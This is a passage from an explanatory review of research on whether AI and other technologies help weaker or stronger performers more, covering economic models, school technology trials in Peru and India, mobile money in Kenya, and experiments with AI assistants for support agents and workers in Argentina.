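| Extra harm, if a skilled success does 20 times as much | 9 units | 20 units |

Each skilled attacker's chance of success rises by 10 percentage points, and each unskilled attacker's by less than 1. But the unskilled group is much larger, so it adds nine successes while the skilled group adds one. If every success did the same harm, 90% of the new harm would come from unskilled attackers. If a skilled success did nine times as much harm as an unskilled one, the two groups would add equal harm. At 20 times as much, most of the new harm would come from skilled attackers.

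Which case holds depends on how many people in each group try, how much AI raises their success rate, and how much harm each success does. It also depends on whether AI changes the number of attempts or the harm per success. With 5,000 unskilled attackers instead of 1,000, the unskilled would add 45 units and overtake the skilled again.

The increase in unskilled people's success rate is especially hard to measure. If 100 volunteers with AI each had a 1% chance of success, all of them would fail 37% of the time. Even if each had a 3% chance, all of them would fail in about one trial in twenty. Yet among 1,000 attackers, a 1% success rate would mean 10 successes and a 3% rate would mean 30. So a trial in which every novice fails can show that novices rarely succeed without showing that the total danger from them is small.

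Chen and Meng argue that AI can make workers more alike while making society less equal, because the money that used to reward skill goes to whoever owns scarce assets such as data, computing power and distribution networks. Suppose a firm with valuable data pays its skilled worker 100 and its unskilled worker 60, while a firm without such data pays 90 and 50. AI then halves the reward for skill but makes the data more valuable, so the first firm pays 130 and 110 and the second pays 80 and 60. The pay gap within each firm falls from 40 to 20, but the gap between the best and worst paid of the four workers rises from 50 to 70.

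When Chen and Meng set their model's parameters using published estimates, the relative spread of wages within an occupation fell by 21%. Overall inequality rose by 0.005 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). They had fitted the model to six figures, including that 0.005, so the rise is not a finding. Whether inequality rises or falls depends on how much of their profits firms share with workers, and on who controls the AI. If good open-weight models are cheap and widely available, owning a lot of capital matters less, and inequality could fall. Chen and Meng claim to identify a mechanism, "not a verdict".

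### How AI can reduce effort and skill

The examples so far assume that people try as hard with AI as without it. In the basic model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), people choose how much effort to make. Skill, effort and AI all contribute to a result, and people stop when more effort is no longer worth it. Suppose they stop at a result of 100. Without AI, a novice whose skill supplies 40 puts in 60 of effort, and an expert whose skill supplies 80 puts in 20. If AI supplies 30, the novice cuts back to 30 of effort and still reaches 100, while the expert makes no effort and reaches 110. In an experiment that measured only output, AI would appear to help the expert and not the novice, even though it saved the novice more work.

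If people learn through effort, those who make less effort because they use AI may also lose skill. Toyama worries about this happening to students who let ChatGPT write their drafts. The loss of skill can lower overall output. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100, an unskilled one produces 60, and 80% of workers are skilled, so the average is 92. AI raises their output to 105 and 70, but people practise less and eventually only half of them are skilled. The average falls to 87.5, even though AI raises output at each skill level. Aouad and colleagues find that this can happen when skills fade quickly and depend heavily on effort. They think it more likely with advanced or newly learnt skills than with basic ones.

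Unreliable AI can open a gap between people who would otherwise have done equally well. Suppose an AI does the whole job 80% of the time and contributes nothing the rest of the time, and a unit of effort is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of adding a unit of output. A novice who can't tell when the AI has failed makes no effort, because it would be wasted 80% of the time. If the novice's skill supplies 20 out of 100 without effort, the novice's average result is 84. An expert who can recognise the failures fixes them and always gets 100. Without AI, both would have worked until they reached 100.

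The novice may be content with this, since it saves a lot of effort and lowers quality slightly, but only the expert is still practising. Aouad and colleagues use a model to show that, over time, a population can split into a highly skilled group and a poorly skilled one, with few people in between. The model does not measure how often this happens.

### AI that advises and AI that works alone

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) considers how AI would change wages across a whole economy. People in its model differ in the share of problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable do routine work and take the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, who have limited time to help. The paper compares an AI that can only give advice with an autonomous one that can also do the routine work.

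The least knowledgeable people gain more from AI that only advises than from AI that can also work on its own. In one case that Ide and Talamàs plot, knowledge is spread evenly across the population, the AI can solve 85% of problems, and each question takes half the time a person needs to attempt a job. By their equations, the least knowledgeable person earns about 0.36 without AI, 0.43 with autonomous AI and 0.85 with advice-only AI, where 1 is the value of a finished job. Advice from advice-only AI is almost free, but firms that use autonomous AI for advice have to pay for what it would have produced on its own.

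People near the top of the scale earn more with autonomous AI than with AI that only gives advice. Autonomous AI does routine work for them to supervise, whereas advice-only AI can't do that work and may compete with them as an adviser. Total output is also higher with autonomous AI, so a rule limiting AI to giving advice would reduce both inequality and output.

Autonomous AI that isn't very capable can hurt the least knowledgeable people, because it competes with them for routine work and the best human advisers stop helping them in order to supervise the AI. A more capable autonomous AI benefits both the most and the least knowledgeable, because it also gives the latter good advice. People whose knowledge matches the AI's always lose. Asking only whether AI helps novices or experts more is therefore too narrow, since both may gain at the expense of people in the middle.

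Ide and Talamàs point out that the experiments in which AI narrowed gaps tested AI that gives advice, so AI agents may not have the same effect. But their reasons for expecting a different result depend on wages and competition. A person working alone with an AI agent doesn't compete with it for a job or lose a human adviser to it, so their model is a poor guide to what that person could achieve.

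### Ceilings and regression to the mean

A ceiling on scores can make AI appear to help weaker users more when it doesn't. Suppose AI improves both of our original users' work by 30 points. The weaker one goes from 20 to 50. The stronger one should go from 80 to 110, but the test stops at 100, so the recorded gain is only 20. A ceiling can also understate an advantage for stronger users. If AI instead multiplied both users' scores by 1.5, the stronger user would gain 40 points and the weaker user 10, but the test would record gains of 20 and 10.

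If many experts get full marks without AI, the task may be too easy to show how much AI helps them. Researchers can then set a harder task or measure how long people take. The opposite problem, a floor, arises when a task is so hard that novices fail with or without help. If AI raised a novice's chance of success at each of five steps from 10% to 30%, the chance of completing all five would still be only 0.2%. Researchers would probably find no effect if they recorded only finished jobs, but they would find a large one if they scored each step.

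Regression to the mean can create the same illusion. Suppose the average score is 50 and luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores. People who scored 20 on the first test will then average 26 on a second one, and people who scored 80 will average 74, without any help. If everyone receives an AI that has no effect between the two tests, it will seem to have helped the low scorers and hurt the high scorers by 6 points each.

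Regression to the mean matters a lot here because all ten experiments in Benzell and Myers's list sort workers by their earlier output. A randomised comparison group solves most of the problem, because its weak performers' scores rise by the same amount through this effect. Grouping people by something more stable than one day's score also helps. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), for example, groups them by education (see *Where AI helps weaker performers most*).

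Luck in the first test also distorts a properly randomised comparison, but in the other direction, making the difference between the groups' gains look smaller than it is. Some people who score as weak or strong are really average, so the two groups are more alike than they should be. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in first-test scores and the effect of AI changes steadily with skill, a true difference of 10 points between the groups' gains will show up as 8.

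## Field experiments with computers and phones in poorer countries

Most of the randomised trials that can test the amplification thesis took place in schools. Pupils in a trial study the same subjects with the same computers, and a test beforehand measures how well each did without them. If the thesis holds for individual pupils, those who already did well should gain most. If it holds for organisations, computers should help most in schools that already teach well. Either version could be true without the other, since weak pupils may attend good schools.

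### Laptops with little support

Laptops from One Laptop per Child, the charity whose founder debated Toyama, reached more than 40 countries. In Peru, researchers randomly chose 296 of 531 rural primary schools to receive them from 2009 and used the other 235 for comparison. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed the schools and their pupils for ten years. The laptops improved pupils' computer skills but had no significant effect on their academic performance. There was some evidence that pupils with laptops moved up through the grades more slowly. The laptops also had no significant effect on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school or went to university.

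VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), the researchers' summary of a 2024 version of the study, reports that skill at using the laptops rose by 0.4 SD. In the national exams for second-graders, the researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 SD in maths or 0.03 SD in reading. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point, which was only just significant at the looser 10% level after correcting for testing several outcomes.

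By the end of 2009, the schools had almost one laptop per pupil, each with about 200 e-books and 39 applications. Most teachers also received a 40-hour training course, but their digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in class. Some comparison schools got laptops from 2011 onwards, which would hide part of any later benefit, though the comparison schools always had far fewer.

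These results fit Toyama's claim that technology cannot make up for a lack of teaching ability. But they test only half of his thesis, because all the schools were rural and there were no strong schools for comparison. The results would look the same if laptops of this kind didn't improve anyone's maths.

Evidence from richer countries suggests that a lack of capacity can't fully explain the Peruvian results. Schools in these countries presumably had more money and better-trained teachers than schools in rural Peru. Yet Linden (2008), in *Complement or Substitute?*, cites studies of computers in Israeli and Dutch schools and of subsidised internet access in American ones, none of which found that results improved. In England, investment in school technology did raise results, particularly in English. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017), in *Disrupting Education?*, reviewed trials from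 several countries and also found no sign that hardware alone improved learning. They think this is because it did little to change teaching and sometimes took time away from independent study.

### The same software in place of lessons and outside them

Linden ran two trials of maths software in the Indian state of Gujarat with Gyan Shala, a charity that runs low-cost schools for poor families. Its teachers are local women who mostly lack the qualifications for a government teaching job, and they follow a script that sets out each 15 minutes of the day. The schools seem to work well. In a 2003 test, Gyan Shala's third-graders did better in almost every subject than third- and fourth-graders at public schools in a nearby city.

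The software gave children exercises on roughly what their class was learning that day. It ran on old donated computers with split screens, so one child could answer with the keyboard and another with the mouse. Teachers only had to switch the machines on and send the children over in groups.

| | In place of lessons | Before or after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| School year | 2004–05 (second half) | 2005–06 (all year) |
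| Schools | 23 | 37 |
| Children at the start | 779 | 1,377 |
| Average effect on maths | −0.57 SD | +0.28 SD |
| Effect by earlier score | Similar losses at all levels | +0.47 SD for the weakest third, about +0.12 SD for the strongest |

A loss of 0.57 SD would move a child from the middle of the class to below about 72% of classmates. Linden considers a loss this large plausible because the computers took up a third of the three-hour school day.

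The difference between the two trials is less certain than either result, because schools were randomly assigned to receive the software but not to whether they used it outside lessons. Gyan Shala planned to run it outside lessons in both years, but local administrators decided otherwise in the first. The second trial was also in more urban areas and lasted longer. The average gain of 0.28 SD is uncertain too, because it was significant under only one of Linden's two statistical methods.

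Toyama cites Linden in support of the amplification thesis, and the first trial does suggest that computers can't replace good teaching. But it doesn't fit well with Warschauer's finding that good schools benefit more from computers. Suppose an hour of lessons raises scores by 5 points in a good school and 1 point in a bad one, and an hour with the software raises them by 3 points in either. Replacing an hour of lessons with the software would lower scores by 2 points in the good school and raise them by 2 in the bad one. Adding an hour with the software after lessons would raise scores by 3 points in both. So people with more capacity have more to lose when technology replaces something they already do well.

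The second trial's results for weak pupils are even harder to reconcile with the thesis. These pupils had the same software as everyone else and gained about four times as much as the strongest pupils. Linden's explanation is that the software reviewed what the teacher had just taught, so it offered little to a child who had understood the lesson. A defender of the thesis could reply that the software amplified the school's good lessons but, as with vaccines, this reply concerns the school's capacity rather than the pupils'.

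The evidence for this difference is only suggestive. A gap as large as the one between the weakest and strongest thirds would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time, just short of the usual standard for significance. Linden also compared pupils by sex, religion, caste and grade, which gave several chances to find a difference by chance alone.

One of those other comparisons gives the thesis some support. Third-graders gained 0.52 SD and second-graders only 0.08 SD, perhaps because the older children were better at working through the exercises alone. But among the weakest third of pupils, both grades gained about 0.5 SD, so the second-graders who most needed the practice were evidently able to use the software.

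The design of a programme can also change which pupils benefit. Linden describes another Indian trial, this one of English teaching, in which stronger children gained relatively more from a self-paced programme, while weaker children gained more from structured games in which teachers reviewed earlier lessons.

### Software that finds the pupil's level

Gyan Shala's software followed the class, so a child who was years behind would still see that day's topic. Mindspark, made by the Indian company Educational Initiatives, instead tests each pupil and starts from what they can already do. A sixth-grader who can't subtract gets subtraction exercises, which become harder or easier depending on the answers. Mindspark also uses patterns in a pupil's mistakes to identify what they have misunderstood.

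Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian tested the Mindspark software in Delhi with 619 pupils from five public schools, nearly all of them in grades 6 to 9. A lottery gave 314 of them free places at after-school centres, where each session had 45 minutes on the software and 45 minutes of group study with an instructor. The average sixth-grader was about two and a half grades behind in maths, and the average ninth-grader about four and a half. Pupils in the same grade were as much as five or six grades apart, so almost any lesson would be at the wrong level for much of the class.

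Muralidharan and colleagues' 2019 article reports that after four and a half months, the lottery winners were ahead by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi, although they had attended an average of 58% of sessions. Gains were similar for pupils in the bottom, middle and top thirds of earlier scores. In the comparison group, the weakest third made no detectable progress over the same months, despite attending school.

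Muralidharan and colleagues describe the absolute gains as similar across pupils, but the gains relative to what pupils would have learned without the programme as much greater for weak pupils. If a weak pupil would have learned 0.02 SD and instead learns 0.39 SD, the programme has multiplied their progress by almost 20, but that multiple would change greatly if the 0.02 were slightly different. The absolute gains are more reliable evidence, and they are enough to count against the thesis, under which stronger pupils should have gained more.

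Only 533 pupils took the final test, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference between weaker and stronger pupils' gains. The families had also volunteered, so the trial can't show what the software would do for pupils who don't want extra lessons.

Pupils' gains in maths were all on questions below their grade level, and their marks in the schools' own maths exams did not significantly improve. In Hindi, where they were less far behind, they also did better on grade-level questions and in school exams. A pupil four years behind in maths can catch up by a year and still fail the exam. If researchers had used only grade-level tests, they would have concluded that the software taught no maths. If a certificate or a job depends on passing, the stronger pupils may be the only ones whose gains help them get it.

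The Delhi centres combined several kinds of help, so the trial can't show which mattered. De Barros and Ganimian, in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, tested the effect of matching exercises to each pupil's level in a trial with 1,528 pupils in Rajasthan. All of them used Mindspark in school. Half got exercises at their own level, and the other half got only exercises for their official grade. After nine months, the average difference was 0.05 SD, which was not significant, but the weakest quarter did 0.22 SD better with exercises at their own level.

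These figures imply that the other three-quarters of pupils gained roughly nothing from the feature. This makes sense, because a pupil who is up to date gets much the same exercises with or without it. Exercises for a pupil's official grade require knowledge of earlier material, and matching the exercises to the pupil largely removes that requirement. The trial does not show that weak pupils gained more from Mindspark as a whole, because every group used it.

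De Barros and Ganimian had planned the comparison in advance, which makes the result for weak pupils more credible, but the result was significant only at the 10% level after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Nearly 30% of pupils missed the final test. The schools also selected pupils by an entrance exam, and the typical pupil used the software for only about five and a half hours in nine months. Lottery winners in Delhi attended about 50 sessions on average, so they would have used it for over 37 hours. The feature might therefore have a larger effect in ordinary schools or with more practice.

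An earlier trial in the city of Vadodara had similar results with simpler software. Fourth-graders there played maths games that covered material from the first three grades. Banerjee, Duflo and Linden (2011), in *Computer-assisted learning*, report a gain of 0.37 SD after one year, slightly larger for the weakest pupils. All these programmes gave weak pupils exercises they could do, but only Mindspark matched the exercises to each pupil's level.

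### Who makes sure that pupils use the software

If weak pupils can gain as much as strong ones, the school's capacity may matter more than the pupil's. A recent trial in the state of Uttar Pradesh tested this more directly than the others. All 83 government boarding schools in the trial had access to Khan Academy, a free website with lessons and exercises. Some schools, chosen at random, also got a member of staff whose only job was to keep the computer lab running. This person fixed the internet connection, set up pupils' accounts, protected the weekly practice time and coordinated the exercises with teachers.

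Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) report in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* that use of the software rose from 7 minutes a week to 47. Over 31 weeks, maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation compared with schools that had only the software, and pupils at all levels of achievement benefited. Toyama could reasonably claim this as strong support, because pupils learned far more from the same website when a capable person supervised its use.

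The experiment had no schools with the extra staff but no software, so it can't show whether the staff and the software multiplied each other's effects. Some of the gain may have come from more supervised maths practice. The closest evidence is from a separate trial of after-school group tutoring in Delhi, which used no software and, according to Muralidharan and colleagues, had no effect on test scores. If extra staff alone would have done as little in Uttar Pradesh, then neither the staff nor the software had much effect without the other.

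The necessary capacity does not seem to be rare, however. Instructors at the Delhi centres had to get on with children and pass a very basic test of maths and language, but needed no teaching qualification or particular level of schooling. They earned much less than public-school teachers. Toyama's examples of success often depended on an exceptional organisation or a local champion, but the Delhi centres apparently only had to hire somebody and give them a clear job.

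Mindspark also worked when researchers moved it into ordinary school hours. According to J-PAL, a research centre specialising in trials of anti-poverty programmes, this trial involved 80 schools in Rajasthan and about 6,500 pupils. Each school with the software had someone in charge of the lab. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, found gains of 0.22 SD in maths and 0.20 SD in Hindi after 18 months, and the gains were proportional to the time pupils spent on the software. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that use fell when the programme later reduced lab staff, but recovered after the organisers noticed and worked with the schools. By 2024–25, over 2,200 government schools were using Mindspark.

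The lab staff provided what the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* calls "analog complements", the non-digital things people need to benefit from technology. The report groups these into regulations, skills and institutions. For example, an online shop needs rules that let it compete with established businesses, customers who can use the internet and a government that enforces contracts. The idea is close to Toyama's, but it focuses on what is missing and whether somebody could supply it, rather than on which people or countries are already strong.

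The report also shows that digital projects funded by the World Bank succeeded more often in countries with better institutions. The amplification thesis predicts this, but new roads and clinics probably also do better in well-governed countries. The finding is therefore weak evidence for the thesis unless institutions matter more to digital projects than to other kinds.

### Mobile money

M-PESA lets people in Kenya send money by text message and deposit or withdraw cash through local agents, often shopkeepers. It started in 2007, and within about a decade 96% of households had at least one user. Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, estimate that it lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the country's total, out of extreme poverty. They also estimate that it led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation.

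Suri and Jack surveyed households between 2008 and 2014 and compared those that gained many M-PESA agents within a kilometre in the first two years with those that gained few. Agents were not assigned to places at random, so the comparison is fair only if they did not set up in places that were going to prosper anyway. In support of this, the researchers found that areas that later gained many agents had not been richer before M-PESA arrived, or better at coping with sudden losses of income. But they lost touch with 35% of households outside Nairobi and dropped Nairobi from the later surveys, so the estimates are less reliable than those from a good randomised trial.

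Households headed by women gained most. Where the number of nearby agents had grown by six, they consumed about 18.5% more per person than similar households where it had not grown, and their extreme poverty rate was about 9 percentage points lower. For each extra agent, the percentage rise in their consumption was more than three times that in households headed by men. They also gained more in shillings, since both groups started with fairly similar levels of consumption.

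Suri and Jack checked whether women gained more because they had less education, less wealth or no bank account. Allowing for these differences hardly changed the result, so the extra gain came from something else about households headed by women. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether people with less capacity, such as poorer or less educated people, gained more. It does show that a group with no obvious advantage can benefit most.

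Toyama treats the marketing, distribution and branding behind M-PESA as support for the thesis. The company did need a lot of capacity. Kenya came to have 110,000 mobile-money agents, compared with 2,700 cash machines, and someone had to recruit the agents and keep them supplied with cash. But customers only had to send a text message and find an agent. As with vaccines, when the organisation behind a technology has high capacity, its users can need less.

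M-PESA customers still needed people who could send them money. Suri and Jack's earlier research found that the service helped families through bad times because they received more money, more quickly and from more people. Someone whose relatives are all equally poor would benefit less, even if the service were just as easy for them to use.

### Fast internet and jobs

Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied how fast internet affected employment in 12 countries as undersea cables gradually reached the African coast. They compared changes in employment in places connected to the cables with changes in places that were not. Employment rose substantially where fast internet arrived, including among less educated workers, who might be expected to benefit less because many of the jobs the internet creates require reading, English or computer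 skills. Most of the overall rise was in higher-skilled occupations, but the gains of less educated workers were less concentrated there.

An earlier brief by Hjort and Poulsen for the Cato Institute gives more detail on education. In South Africa, the people who became more likely to have a job were those who had completed primary or secondary school. In the other countries, employment rose among people with primary, secondary or university education, but skilled employment rose most among those with secondary or university education. Hjort and Poulsen concluded that inequality in employment fell. So fast internet may have helped less educated people to find work and more educated people to find skilled work. Whether this counts as equalising depends on whether the outcome is having any job or a skilled one.

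These results may not be real, however. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, a comment on the original paper, Roodman (2024) reanalysed the data and found that most of the results did not hold up. One problem is that Hjort and Poulsen counted places as connected only if they were very close to the cable network, but nearly all their data sources recorded locations too coarsely for such a narrow zone. An error of a few kilometres could put a village in the wrong group. The effects largely disappeared when Roodman used other reasonable methods to map the survey locations or draw the zone. This doesn't prove that fast internet had no effect on jobs, but the study's results are too fragile to show who gained more.

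### What makes prior capacity matter more or less

Prior capacity matters less when the technology adapts to what the user can already do. The laptops given to children in Peru and Mindspark can both offer a child hundreds of exercises, but a child with a laptop has to find the right ones, which requires some idea of what they don't understand. Good pupils are probably better at this. Mindspark chooses exercises for each child, and in Delhi, pupils who were learning almost nothing at school learned about as much from it as the best pupils did. This is evidence against the claim that people who can do little without a technology will gain little from it, although the Delhi pupils also had an instructor in the room.

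Existing capacity matters more when someone has to organise the technology's use. Khan Academy was available to every school in the Uttar Pradesh trial, but without extra staff pupils used it for about a minute a day. This supports the amplification thesis, provided the thesis is about organisations. A rich school might organise the software's use itself, while a poor one may need outside money to hire someone to do it. Giving both schools free software would then widen the gap between them, even though it could have helped their pupils equally.

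Technology is most likely to help weaker users more than stronger ones when it provides something the stronger users already have, as Gyan Shala's software did for children who had not understood the lesson.

Even if a technology narrows the gap between users at first, stronger users can regain their advantage later, when pupils have to pass an exam or M-PESA customers need relatives with money to send. A trial that measures only test scores or first transactions will therefore make the technology look more equalising than it is.

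Experts had also prepared and checked the school programmes' material in advance, so a child using Mindspark did not have to judge its quality. Much AI assistance lacks this advantage. A shopkeeper who asks an AI model how to increase sales has to decide whether the advice is good, and researchers have tested how well business owners in Kenya do this (see *Where AI helps stronger performers most*).

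## Where AI helps weaker performers most

AI can substitute for skill by writing a draft that a weak performer can use almost unchanged. It can also pass on what good workers do. If a company trains a model on records of its best employees' work, newcomers get suggestions much like those of an experienced colleague.

In an early experiment published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks such as reports and delicate emails, and let some of them use ChatGPT. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster. The quality of their work also rose by about 0.45 standard deviations, and those who had done worst without ChatGPT gained most, as *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports.

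### Customer support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found a similar pattern in an ordinary workplace. It studied 5,172 customer support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with software for tasks such as payroll. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. The AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies and technical documents. Its makers had trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

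Most agents who got the assistant received it in late 2020 or early 2021, when a trainer had time for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in these agents' work with changes among agents who did not have the assistant at that point. This is less reliable than a randomised trial because managers chose who went first, and the chosen agents were already solving more problems per hour (2.0 against 1.7). To check for favouritism, the researchers also used the date when the assistant first reached an agent's company, office and team, which depends less on managers' opinions of individuals. That method produced a larger estimated gain.

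In the main analysis, the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of agents gained about 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month gained most, and those with over a year's experience gained nothing. The researchers held experience constant when comparing skill levels and skill constant when comparing experience levels, so the assistant seems to have helped weak agents as well as new ones. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

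The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems once they had the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's recommendations distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have thought of a better one. The agents still followed more of the recommendations over time.

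Agents had to use some judgement, since they followed only 38% of suggestions on average. But a suggested reply is short, and the customer's response soon shows whether it was any good. The assistant also made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. A person who asks a chatbot for a business plan has none of these advantages.

Regression to the mean could explain part of the difference between weak and strong agents, because the researchers grouped agents by their recent performance. It can't explain the whole difference, because the strongest third of agents solved more problems per hour with the assistant, not fewer.

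The assistant could make up for what weak agents lacked because their employer had a large archive of good agents' chats. As with M-PESA, individual users needed less capacity of their own because of the organisation's capacity. A company with no good agents would have had much less expertise to pass on.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar assistant in a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The trial ran for four weeks in early 2024 and included 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Customers rated agents from one to five. The average rating rose by only 0.04 points, but it rose by 0.81 points for the worst-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the best-rated fifth.

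The weakest agents used the assistant in only 39% of their chats, so Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would raise these agents' ratings by 2.1 points. That seems too large an effect for a couple of suggested lines, since the scale has only four points between top and bottom. The researchers grouped agents by their ratings in the previous four weeks, so regression to the mean may explain part of the gain if the analysis didn't fully allow for it.

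The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because measures of time show a similar pattern. Chats became 5.9% shorter for the worst-rated fifth of agents and no shorter for the best-rated fifth. Agents often handled several chats at once, and when the best-rated ones used the assistant, they spent more time away in other chats and took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well.

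### People with different levels of education

Everyone in these two studies was already good enough to get the job. A study inside one company can therefore show whether AI narrows the gaps among people that company would hire, but not whether it narrows the gap between more and less educated people in general.

Guillermo Cruces and colleagues set out to measure this wider gap in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 in Argentina through survey companies. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further course or degree, while the more educated group had completed more than half.

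Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to work out the cause from a short report with text, a chart and a table, then write a reply explaining the cause and proposing a solution. They could earn up to about $18, depending on their performance. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant that was based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without the assistant.

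The table gives scores in SDs, with the average for less educated people without AI set at zero.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
| Later questions, after working without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
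| Later questions, after working with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI raised the less educated group's task score by 1.242 SD and the more educated group's by 0.834 SD. This difference of 0.408 SD closed about 75% of the original gap. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so ratios between scores are meaningless and the result applies only to the absolute gap.

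This is unusually good evidence on who gains more, because Cruces and colleagues planned the comparison in advance and the trial had more than the roughly 800 people needed to detect a difference of this size. The exact difference in gains is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.65 SD. The remaining gap could be between zero and about 0.3 SD.

An AI model marked the answers, and it could have favoured text written by another AI. But two economics students marked a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their marks agreed closely with the model's. The difference between the groups' gains was also similar when models from two other companies did the marking.

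Differences in how people used the assistant may explain why some of the gap remained. In the chat logs, both groups sent about three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the task. But more educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions and worked with it in a more organised way, while less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to copy its text straight into their answer. These are only correlations, but they fit with *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), which found that people who were more skilled at using AI gained more from it (see *Where AI helps stronger performers most*).

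Whether AI can narrow an education gap also depends on the task. Cruces and colleagues deliberately chose one that less educated people would find harder. They cite a 2025 study by Matthias Haslberger and colleagues, who tested a representative sample of working-age people in the UK and found that education made no difference to performance without AI, so there was no education gap for AI to close.

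### How general the pattern is

Programmers show some of the same pattern. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised trials in which companies gave some of their software developers an AI tool that suggested code. Across 4,867 developers, the tool increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, and the paper reports larger gains for less experienced developers. The trials are weak evidence on who gained more, though, because even the average effect is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%) and a difference between two groups is harder to measure.

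A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, could in principle settle the question. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, estimate that generative AI raises productivity by 17% on average, but that average could hide large gains for weak workers, for strong workers or for both. *AI and jobs* is more useful here because it compares experiments by the complexity of the task. It counts a task as complex if at least three of these apply:

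- It needs specialised knowledge.
- Its goal is unclear.
- A mistake in one part can ruin the rest.
- It depends on background information or tools that the AI lacks.

The review classified the tasks by these criteria, without using the results. It concludes that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. The consultants' experiment fits the first conclusion, since the weaker half gained more on tasks that suited the AI (see *Where AI helps stronger performers most*). But a review of this kind can't establish how complex a task has to be before more skilled people gain more.

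Better models may not help weak users even more, although they give those users a better draft to copy. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people needed by about 8%. Larger models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not produce better work than people using smaller models. Merali thinks people stopped once their work seemed good enough.

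If that is right, the minimum standard people reach with AI in practice may rise more slowly than the models' abilities. However, Merali's participants could use only a simple chat window, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The assistants in the other experiments are also old by current standards. Benzell and Myers show that a gap that narrows with one model can widen with a better one, so we can't assume that any of these results hold for the models of late 2026.

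### Whether the gains last without AI

The customer support agents seem to have learned something from their assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the assistant broke down, agents still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. The improvement was greater for agents who had used the assistant longer, and agents who had mostly ignored its suggestions did not improve. Failures were rare and may have coincided with easier chats, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

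In Argentina, less educated people who had used AI did 0.17 SD better on the follow-up questions than those who had not. Both groups answered these questions right after working on a business problem, and the questions were about that same problem. The result therefore shows that the AI users had taken in some of the answer, but not that they had become better at solving business problems.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. Among those who asked it for help with much of the task, fast and slow workers got almost the same task score, but the slower group did 0.67 SD better on the later questions. People chose how long to spend, though, so the slower group may have done better because they were more interested.

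Several other trials found that AI left people no better or worse off once it was gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises four of them:

| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | Software engineers learning an unfamiliar set of coding tools | 17% lower score on a later quiz, and no significant time saved |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 1,222 people across several trials | Better work with AI, but about 0.42 SD worse without it afterwards |
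| Barcaui (2025) | 120 people studying with or without a chatbot | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| Fan and colleagues (2025) | 117 people writing essays | Better essays, but no detectable difference in what they learned |

In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints, but people who ask for solutions may differ in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Those who asked may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

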